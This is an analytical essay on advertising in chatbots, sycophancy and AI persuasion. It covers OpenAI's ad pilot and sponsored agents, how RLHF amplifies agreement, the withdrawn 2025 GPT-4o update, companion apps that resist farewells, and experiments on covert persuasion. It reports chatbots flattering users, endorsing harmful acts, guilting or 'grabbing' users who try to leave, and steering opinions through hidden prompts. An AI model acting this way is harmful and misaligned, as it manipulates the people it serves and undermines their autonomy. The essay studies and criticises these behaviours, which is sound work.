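Within six weeks of the first tests on 9 February 2026, OpenAI's American advertising pilot was bringing in more than $100 million in annualised revenue from over 600 advertisers, according to Babu's Reuters report, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). In May the company let businesses buy advertisements without going through its sales team and pay by the click (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October advertising had reached 89 countries, and OpenAI said that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

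An annualised rate projects the current pace of sales over a year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from advertising. Even at that pace, it would make only about a dollar a year from advertising for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was heading for more than $40 billion in total annualised revenue, so advertising was then perhaps a fortieth of its business. It also reports that OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue by the end of 2026.

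These figures weaken the argument about access, at least for now. Internal documents described in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year. With losses that large, $1 billion from advertising pays for only a small part of the cost of free access, and investors and subscribers must be covering much of the rest. Advertising may one day pay for free access, but only if it grows many times over.

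### Sponsored agents

Since September 2026, OpenAI has been testing a format that looks much more like ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that users can explain what matters to them, ask follow-up questions and then go to the business's website. Selected advertisers in the United States are taking part. OpenAI says that the conversation is labelled, separate from the one the user started and "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers".

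This fits the wording of the promise. ChatGPT has already given its answer about laptops, and the student has chosen to speak to a laptop maker's representative, whose claims they can discount. If influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation, an honest and clearly labelled agent is not manipulative.

A sponsored agent fits the purpose of the promise less well. An ordinary ChatGPT advertisement is a small card beneath a written answer, and this difference in form helps the user tell them apart. A sponsored agent replies in fluent, friendly prose inside the same app, so the user must rely on the label and remember which conversation they are in. In April, The Next Web (2026) raised this concern about a conversational format then in development, describing it as a dialogue that "mimics the interface" people came to ChatGPT for. Experiments are needed to establish whether people notice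 such labels.

If the student tells ChatGPT that they have only $600 and are worried about falling behind, the advertiser does not see it, but OpenAI says that advertisers do see messages sent to them through an advertisement. Someone used to confiding in ChatGPT could easily do the same with a company that wants to sell them something.

A sponsor also has a reason to want its agent to discuss its own products and not a rival's. OpenAI's general rules allow a shop's assistant to decline to discuss competitors. If sponsored agents work the same way, a student could get twenty accurate answers about one laptop without learning that a better one exists. A careful user would treat the agent's answers as advertising and return to ChatGPT to compare products.

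### Other companies

OpenAI came to chatbot advertising later than several of its competitors. Microsoft put search advertisements in Copilot when it was still called Bing Chat, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*. In late 2024 Microsoft was planning a feature that would base advertisements on the whole conversation instead of the latest message. In its demonstration, Microsoft placed the sponsored results below the answer, much as OpenAI does now. Google announced in October 2024 that it would put advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results.

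By January 2026, advertisements were also increasingly common in Google's AI Mode, a more conversational form of search, and in Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus. The AI search company Perplexity began experimenting with advertising in 2024. These examples come from Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist.

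Elon Musk has suggested a form of advertising that would be harder to separate from advice. He said that Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, would show advertising in its responses, and that when a user is trying to solve a problem, "advertising the specific solution would be ideal". The Center for Humane Technology (2025), a group that campaigns on the social effects of technology, quotes this and asks for whom it would be ideal. An advertiser wants its own product to be the solution, whether or not it is the best one for a student with a laptop problem. OpenAI's design at least gives the student an answer that advertisers did not pay for, which the student can compare with the paid one.

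Anthropic publicly criticised OpenAI's decision and ran a series of Super Bowl advertisements ridiculing the company, SiliconANGLE reports. Anthropic sells subscriptions to a competing chatbot, so it has a commercial interest in making advertising look untrustworthy. That does not make the criticism wrong, but users cannot check Anthropic's motives any more easily than OpenAI's.

### The argument from incentives

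Critics mainly argue that a promise is not a technical guarantee, and that a company that depends on advertising will come under pressure to change its product even if it never sells an answer. Neither point requires showing that OpenAI is lying. The Schneier on Security essay blames the priorities of the companies that own AI systems rather than the technology, and calls for commitments that firms keep "consistently and verifiably".

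Separate systems can stop an advertiser from changing an answer while ChatGPT is writing it, but they don't control what OpenAI rewards the model for during training, long before any advertiser bids. The Center for Humane Technology argues that if advertising revenue becomes one of the outcomes developers reward in training, a model may learn to increase it in ways that no engineer designed. In the group's example, a 22-year-old asks how to impress in a job interview, and the chatbot starts with clothes. The job-seeker cannot tell whether this is sensible advice or whether the model has learned that fashion retailers bring in more advertising money than career counsellors.

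The same thing could happen without anyone training a model on revenue. OpenAI could test two versions of ChatGPT that give students equally honest advice about laptops, where the second also tends to finish by mentioning accessories they might need. Users might like both versions equally but click more on the advertisements shown below the second version's answers. If managers choose the second version for that reason, advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers, even though no advertiser asked for anything and the model never saw an advertisement.

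This would violate OpenAI's principles, under which answers depend on what is most helpful to the user. But OpenAI decides what counts as helpful and which version to release, and users cannot check those decisions by reading the finished answer. OpenAI says that in most campaigns advertisers now bid for clicks or for results such as sales. The company therefore earns more when users act on an advertisement, which gives it a stronger reason to prefer answers that leave them in the mood to buy.

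This argument is about what could happen. The Center for Humane Technology gives no example of a deployed chatbot that has learned to steer people in this way, and it wrote before OpenAI published its principles. Researchers have since tested whether models favour sponsors when instructed to and have audited ChatGPT's advertisements. These studies provide more direct evidence than reasoning about incentives.

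Critics also point to Google's history. The company has earned more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001, and advertising typically makes up 80 to 90 percent of its revenue. The Schneier on Security essay argues that, after two decades, Google's search engine serves the company better than its users. Low-quality pages crowd the results, and paid placements are sometimes indistinguishable from the rest. This could happen without Google selling its ordinary rankings, through a long series of small decisions about layout, labelling and how many low-quality pages to tolerate.

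In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recalls. Privacy International advised readers that November to take the company's lack of interest in advertising "with a pinch of salt", because Google and Facebook had also started without advertisements. OpenAI began testing advertisements fifteen months later. Altman had never promised not to sell advertising, but his change of mind shows that financial pressure can overcome stated reluctance. OpenAI could also revise its principles of January 2026.

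The formats have changed quickly as well. In January OpenAI planned to test advertisements at the bottom of answers. By September it was testing sponsored agents, and in October it announced a test of picture advertisements shown while ChatGPT generates an image, as *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports. It has said it wants businesses to interact with users in "more native ways". Every format so far has carried a label, and none breaks the promise of answer independence. But the company could loosen its limits on advertising considerably, for example by making labels fainter or narrowing its list of sensitive topics, and still say truthfully that no advertiser had influenced an answer.

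Outside inspection would make the promise easier to believe. OpenAI is already developing pilots with two verification firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, but these protect advertisers by assessing whether conversations are suitable places for a brand to appear. An inspection to protect users would examine whether anyone at OpenAI considers advertising revenue when training a model or choosing which version to release. The Center for Humane Technology makes a similar request, calling for transparency about what companies optimise their AI systems for.

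### The commercial cost of losing trust

OpenAI's best reply is that biasing answers towards advertisers would hurt its own business. People use ChatGPT for important and personal tasks because they trust it, and they can switch to another chatbot if they stop trusting it. The Next Web also describes trust as OpenAI's most valuable asset, but warns that the company could end up sacrificing it for new revenue. Analysts quoted by Babu thought that even labelled advertisements might annoy some customers and damage their trust.

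OpenAI says that this has not happened. In March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed the advertisements. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong during the expansion. This is reasonable evidence that clearly separated advertisements do not drive people away, but poor evidence that the answers are independent, because people who cannot detect a bias will go on trusting a biased chatbot. The commercial penalty deters abuses that users are likely to discover, but does much less to deter a gradual change in emphasis that even the company's own staff might not recognise as advertising.

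A leaked document showing that OpenAI had tuned answers for revenue would still be very damaging, because the company has promised otherwise in writing and repeated the promise in almost every announcement about advertising. Suspicion can also hurt a company that keeps its word. The Schneier on Security essay mentions widespread speculation, before the tests had begun, among users who believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's responses. If those users were wrong, OpenAI was losing trust over something it had not done, and would have gained from letting outsiders check.

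The comparison with Google also partly favours OpenAI. A company that gets most of its revenue from advertising risks little by irritating users who pay it nothing. OpenAI gets most of its revenue from other sources, including subscribers and businesses that pay for good answers, and it would be foolish to risk that income for advertising that brings in a fortieth of the total. This protection will weaken if advertising becomes a much larger share of the business, as it would have to for advertising to pay for free access.

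## The argument that design for engagement is the larger problem

A provider could profit from changing its chatbot's answers even if it gave advertisers no influence over them. Users who stay longer, return and confide in the chatbot are more likely to subscribe or see advertisements, and the provider learns more about them. The provider also controls the training and the system prompt, so it has more power over the answers than any outsider. It can make the chatbot more agreeable in every conversation, not just those relevant to an advertiser's product. Critics who take this view are more concerned about why a chatbot praises a student's choice of laptop than about which laptop it recommends.

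Plaisance makes this argument in the April 2026 column, which also appears as QOSHE's *The Many Ways Chatbot Tools Can Manipulate Us*. Plaisance writes that developers regularly adjust their chatbots to be agreeable enough to keep people using them without becoming sycophantic. Plaisance cites no evidence that a company has set the level of agreeableness to keep people using its product. There is better evidence that ordinary training makes models agreeable, and that people like agreeable answers even when those answers mislead them.

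### How training produces agreement

Researchers call tuning on people's ratings reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this can turn a bias in the ratings into a larger bias in the model. Suppose a student writes, "Gaming laptops have the longest battery life, don't they?" They usually don't. Training on such a question has four steps:

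1. The model produces several answers. Some agree with the student and others correct the mistake.
2. Raters compare the answers in pairs. Some raters prefer the agreeing answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the misconception.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, without letting it move too far from where it started.

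In the idealised version of the last step, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly the developer makes training favour high scores. Say the chatbot first agrees with the student 40 percent of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 73 percent of comparisons. The usual formula for turning choices into scores then gives agreeing answers one point more than corrections. After training, the chatbot agrees 64 percent of the time if β is 1, and 83 percent if β is 2. A chatbot that first agreed only 1 percent of the time would agree less than 3 percent of the time with β at 1, so the effect is greatest when the chatbot already gave both answers often.

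The same process makes a model less sycophantic if raters reward corrections. To see how often each outcome happens, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch made agreement more common, and on the rest it made agreement less common.

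*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is "not a fixable bug" because a rater's choice between two answers cannot show whether the rater found one better or merely more agreeable, however many choices are collected. But a developer can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering it whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and they cite earlier research in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. They did not train a model with their own version, and they warn that implied agreement is hard to detect. Such a penalty is most promising for factual mistakes, and it is much less clear what to penalise when someone asks whether they were right to miss a friend's wedding.

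### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described one such failure in detail. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

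Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". The company had no sycophancy test that could have checked their impression, and it released the update because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

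In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model.

OpenAI released a model because users liked it, despite its own experts' doubts, and withdrew it within days. The quick withdrawal is hard to reconcile with a policy of flattering users, but a company that follows its users' preferences can evidently end up with a flattering chatbot it did not want. This one was flattering enough to embarrass the company publicly, and a milder version might have stayed in use.

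### Flattery and personal conflicts

The best evidence on how flattery affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study behind the Scientific American article. The researchers first gave 11 models 11,587 prompts of three kinds. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's actions 39 percent of the time. The models' rate was on average 48 percent higher, which appears to mean percentage points. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

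The remaining prompts were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case the community had said yes, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts, and random guessing would have favoured the writer about half the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the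 opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Afterwards participants rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows how the approving replies changed these ratings compared with the disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
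|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a supposedly human or AI adviser | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read approving ones. Participants still rated the quality of the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher. In the live chat, they were 13 percent more willing to return to the approving chatbot with similar questions. People who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much, so an "AI" label would do little to protect them.

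The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This is where flattery affects autonomy most directly, because users who want an outside opinion miss a consideration they could have weighed. They may not notice the omission, since participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The "dependence" in the paper's title is also only a stated intention to return after one encounter, which is much weaker than relying on a chatbot every day. But people still preferred the adviser who approved of them, and that is enough to give providers a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

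### Companion apps at the moment of farewell

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many make more money the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps respond when someone says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving, 200 times for each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user there, from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. In some replies the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or said it was lonely, and in others it described physically holding the user back. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none.

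To measure the effect, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion instead replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other manipulative replies kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages, which rose from almost none to three or four, while the time people stayed rose about sixfold.

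People stayed because the "one more thing" message aroused their curiosity or because some of the other messages provoked them into answering back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even to a chatbot that had "grabbed" them by the arm. The chatbots' messages are a clearer case of manipulation by pressure than any of the laptop examples.

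De Freitas and colleagues also asked 1,137 people how they would react to a company whose chatbot said such things. On a 100-point scale, their inclination to abandon the app was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after a needy one and 74 after a coercive one. After the "one more thing" message, the most effective tactic, it was 43. Fear of losing customers might stop a company from deploying a possessive chatbot, but not one that makes people curious.

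The researchers do not know whether developers wrote these tactics into the chatbots' instructions, whether training rewarded them, or whether they arose in some other way. Several of the apps let people choose from a range of characters, and some of the tactics may simply fit a melodramatic character. Flourish's results suggest that a provider can avoid the problem, whatever causes it.

### A single task and a continuing relationship

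The relationships chapter of Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Manzini, Gabriel and colleagues, contrasts using a search engine with talking repeatedly to an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. Memory and repetition can create "interpersonal continuity", and people ordinarily build close, trusting relationships through repeated contact. Experiments lasting a few minutes cannot test the chapter's concern about this.

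A student who has spent a year telling a chatbot about money troubles and a break-up has more reason to accept its advice than one who asks a single question about laptops. The advice is also much harder to check than an answer about laptops, which the student can compare with the specifications. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that emotional attachment gives a developer considerable influence over a user's beliefs and feelings, and can undermine autonomy even if the developer does not intend to manipulate anyone. Some users also come to feel responsible for a companion's supposed needs and neglect their own.

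The chapter's tests of a relationship are whether it benefits people, helps them develop, respects their autonomy and meets their needs. A chatbot could please someone every evening and still fail most of these tests. Ratings of individual answers would not reveal this, because they record how someone felt about one reply, not whether a year of such replies has made them lonelier. Plaisance complains that developers have largely built chatbots for separate tasks and ignored what happens when people use them for companionship.

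There is little direct evidence on these long-term effects. De Freitas and colleagues found that the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so that tactic does not depend on a relationship. Users' reactions to losing a familiar chatbot are more informative. When the developers of the companion app Replika added safety measures that made its chatbots colder, some users said they were "heartbroken" and compared the change to losing a loved one.

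OpenAI's users reacted similarly in 2025, when GPT-5 was much less agreeable than its predecessor. In QOSHE's copy of the column, Plaisance writes that the change left "millions of users traumatized" but gives no source for that number. Such distress is evidence of the attachment that critics fear. However, OpenAI's decision to make its product less ingratiating counts against the idea that providers always tune for attachment.

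### Whether users want it

Those customers could reply that they liked the old chatbot and that nobody had tricked them. If autonomy matters, their preference should count for something. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Most participants resisted manipulation that they recognised as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. A provider that removed every trace of flattery would override these people's wishes.

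However, participants often missed flattery or took it for ordinary chatbot behaviour. People who mistake flattery for an honest opinion are not getting what they asked for, unlike those who knowingly seek out a flatterer and can recognise that choice as their own.

Users may also want warmth more than agreement. In the experiment where Cheng and colleagues varied the wording, approval affected how right people felt and how willing they were to apologise, but a friendly tone made no significant difference. A chatbot could therefore tell someone kindly that they owe their sister an apology. This may be difficult in practice, because Shi and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic.

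### Whether sycophancy is a defect or a policy

Providers can also deny that they are trying to hold people's attention. OpenAI promises in its advertising principles not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The promise is plausible, since subscribers pay a fixed fee but cost more to serve the longer they chat. But OpenAI still benefits when people come back, and it lists "usage patterns" among the measures it checks when it tests a new model on a small group of users. It could keep its promise about time and still tend to release whichever version people use most.

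A training defect and a commercial motive can also coexist. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, a review of 28 studies, Zinke-Wehlmann notes that manipulation may emerge even if no designer intends it, because training for engagement favours it. A company has less reason to fix such a defect quickly if it keeps customers coming back.

The situations in which chatbots flatter users or appeal to their emotions give some clues about why they do it. If flattery is only a by-product of ratings, it should appear wherever raters like agreement, including on trivia questions where a wrong answer earns the company nothing. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on such questions. If a company is using emotional appeals to keep customers, the appeals should cluster at moments when they can earn the company money, such as when someone says goodbye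 or tries to cancel a subscription. The companion apps fit this second pattern better, although the audit did not check whether they made such appeals just as often earlier in the conversation.

Researchers could measure the effect of user feedback by training two otherwise identical copies of a model, only one of them on users' ratings. But investigators would need company records to establish a motive. The most useful records would show whether managers rejected or kept a version once they knew it retained more users by flattering them. OpenAI's account of April 2025 is a partial record of this kind, but OpenAI chose what to include.

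### How recent models score

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 short conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, and a separate copy of it scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 kinds of manipulation. Sycophantic feedback was among the three most common kinds, averaging more than 3 points, while sycophantic answers averaged less than 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models had average totals above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, which suggests that developers can improve a model without making it more manipulative.

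These scores do not measure how often the models flatter ordinary users, because each test gave the chatbot an objective in a hidden instruction and used another language model as the user. Cheng and colleagues used more natural questions, but they tested their models between March and August 2025, and OpenAI and Google have released newer models since both studies. OpenAI should have more recent figures if it has kept its promise to test for sycophancy before each release.

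## The argument that the danger is overstated

Sceptics accept that chatbots can flatter people and that companies would like to influence their answers, but doubt that this changes what many people believe or buy. Two of the most prominent sceptics, Simon and Altay (2025), concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that commentators had overestimated generative AI's influence on the 2024 elections. They had been sceptical since at least 2023, when *Misinformation reloaded?* described fears about AI-generated misinformation as "overblown".

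Simon and Altay write mainly about politics, while several economists defend targeted advertising. Between them, they and other researchers offer four reasons for calm:

1. Sellers, search engines and newspapers have always shaped what people hear, usually with small effects.
2. Chatbots persuade people about as well as other people do.
3. Alarming experiments show what chatbots can do in ideal conditions, which are rare in ordinary use.
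4. A chatbot that misleads people will lose them when they find out.

### Older forms of influence

Simon and Altay doubt that online political advertising changes many votes, even though campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements during the 2024 US presidential election. They cite a review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. Commercial advertising also does less than most people assume, since spending 1 percent more typically raises sales by only about a tenth of a percent. Simon and Altay suggest that fears about AI are so common partly because people think others are more gullible than themselves.

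Other writers argue that advertising benefits users. The R Street Institute, in *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake*, agrees with OpenAI that advertising makes AI available to people who can't afford a subscription. The economist Collis, in *Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data Driven Economy Presentation Slides*, describes an experiment that tests whether advertisements make a free service worse. Since 2013, Facebook has withheld advertisements from a random 0.5 percent of its users. Collis and co-authors asked users how much money they would want to give up Facebook for a month. Those who saw no advertisements wanted $31.95 on average, and those who saw them wanted $31.04, a difference that is not statistically significant.

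More than half of the co-authors worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company. The experiment could have missed a difference of less than about $3, and it measures annoyance better than manipulation, since people who don't realise that an advertisement misled them would not value Facebook any less.

Targeting helps advertisers. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* summarises research in which many kinds of business benefited substantially from data about what people do outside Meta's platforms. Implement Consulting Group's *Personal Touch* (2025), which Google commissioned, puts the value of personalised advertising to European competitiveness at €100 billion. But these gains may not reach consumers. Cristobal Cheyre, who spoke at the same workshop as Collis, contrasted the view that targeting helps people find products and pays for free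 services with the view that the companies selling targeted advertising face little competition and keep most of the gains. He considers the evidence on how targeting affects consumers inconclusive.

Defenders of advertising can consistently say that it barely affects people and that businesses benefit greatly from it, because a tiny effect on each person is valuable to a company that reaches millions. For the same reason, a small average effect does not show that there is little to worry about. If covert promotion misled one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users, it would mislead 1.2 million people.

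The older influence was not always harmless either. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* reports that Google's founders once expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Chatbots also lack a safeguard that newspapers have. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same advertisement, so a competitor or journalist can object to it, but a chatbot's recommendation may be seen by only one person.

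### Chatbots and human persuaders

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 direct comparisons of language models with human persuaders, drawn from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not a detectable difference (95 percent confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093).

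The results varied widely, and about 76 percent of the variation reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. Together, the choice of model, the topic and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message seemed to explain most of those differences, but no single factor did. Hölbling and colleagues warn that, with only 12 comparisons, their combined analysis may have found patterns that would not hold up in new studies.

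"No difference" here means that models persuaded people about as well as humans did, not that they failed to persuade anyone. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is one of the seven studies. In its first experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each added about 13 percentage points to support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees. About 5 of those points remained a month later.

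Both sides can therefore use the meta-analysis. Sceptics can read it as showing that a chatbot is one more persuader among many. The Schneier on Security essay cites what appears to be an earlier version, with eight studies, as a warning that models are at least as persuasive as people. Critics can add that chatbots are far cheaper and talk to each user in private. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation to run the model. A laptop maker could not afford to send a skilled salesperson to every student, but it could use a chatbot to talk to all of them at once.

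The critics have the stronger case. The meta-analysis, which found models and people equally persuasive, covered research only up to May 2025, and newer models have since become more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some members of Chen's team found that leading models now persuade people more effectively than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had strong financial incentives to win. On a 100-point scale, the models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

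The models won by supplying more information. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. This supports the sceptics' view that chatbots have no mysterious power over people, but chatbots in ordinary use are not held to human speed and length.

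The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. This decline matters in an election campaign that lasts a year, but much less when a student asks for advice and buys a laptop the same afternoon.

### Ideal conditions and ordinary use

Dramatic results often come from unusual conditions. Srivastav and colleagues, for example, chose prompts that were likely to produce covert influence. The largest effect of rewording a prompt is also naturally greater than the average effect. Simon points out in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that experimenters pay people to talk to persuasive chatbots, which people might not do otherwise.

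Chen and colleagues found that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. But they also found that chatbots would be harder to use on a large scale because few people volunteer to talk to them. One $200 advertising campaign produced only 55 conversations.

Even this cost comparison is biased in the chatbot's favor. The researchers assumed that a video advertisement would be only 1 percent as effective in real life as in their experiment, but did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. The median estimate from the experts they consulted was 14 percent, which would lower the advertisement's cost to about $7 per voter. However, while a political campaign would have difficulty recruiting people, a provider like OpenAI already has more than a billion users.

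In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what such a provider could do. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group unknowingly used a version whose system prompt instructed it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

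Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, this corresponds to a shift in support of about 1 percentage point from the covert persuasion and 21 from the open conversation.

The covert version rarely had an opportunity to persuade users. It raised the policy in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the policy came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who received more covert arguments were no more persuaded than people who received fewer.

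This is the sceptics' best evidence because it compares covert influence in fairly ordinary use with a standard persuasion experiment on people from the same sample. It suggests that a secret political campaign through a system prompt is ineffective. Velez and colleagues caution that they kept the instruction restrained, and that a company could instead train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources.

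The result is also weaker evidence about shopping. A chatbot has to wait for a relevant conversation to discuss basic income, but a student who asks which laptop to buy is already asking for a recommendation. The student probably also has weaker views about laptop brands than most voters have about politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose sponsored books 22 percent of the time when a search page displayed them and 61 percent of the time when a chatbot promoted them.

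Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. So a large change in opinion may have little practical effect, though behaviour may change even when opinions barely do.

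### Competition and exposure

Simon and Altay argue that trusted news sources have strong reasons not to mislead people with AI, because exposure by a competitor would be "a death sentence" for most of them. Chatbot companies also compete for trust. Anthropic uses the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" (quoted in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*) to invite customers to leave a rival over advertising.

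Velez and colleagues found some evidence of such a penalty. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but only by about 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They trusted the chatbot as much as other participants did and sent it about as many messages. A company might accept that penalty if the covert influence were profitable enough.

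Warning people about AI persuasion can also weaken its influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warnings reduced the persuasive effect of AI by 48 percent across two experiments with 3,208 people. That is a large reduction for such a simple measure, but about half of the effect remained even when participants had just read a warning.

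Users would struggle to expose a misleading chatbot on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt it had lied or made things up. Competing sources can help, but they may be missing in a data void, where Simon and Altay accept that AI-generated content could have more influence. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the answers.

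### How a chatbot could support autonomy

Chatbots can also help people resist manipulation. A student could ask one to compare five laptops by weight, battery life and price, and to explain any unfamiliar terms. They could then paste in a salesperson's pitch and ask what it leaves out. The chatbot might point out that "only two left" is a common way to rush buyers. On the view of Susser and colleagues, this supports autonomy because the student can now weigh an influence that was hidden.

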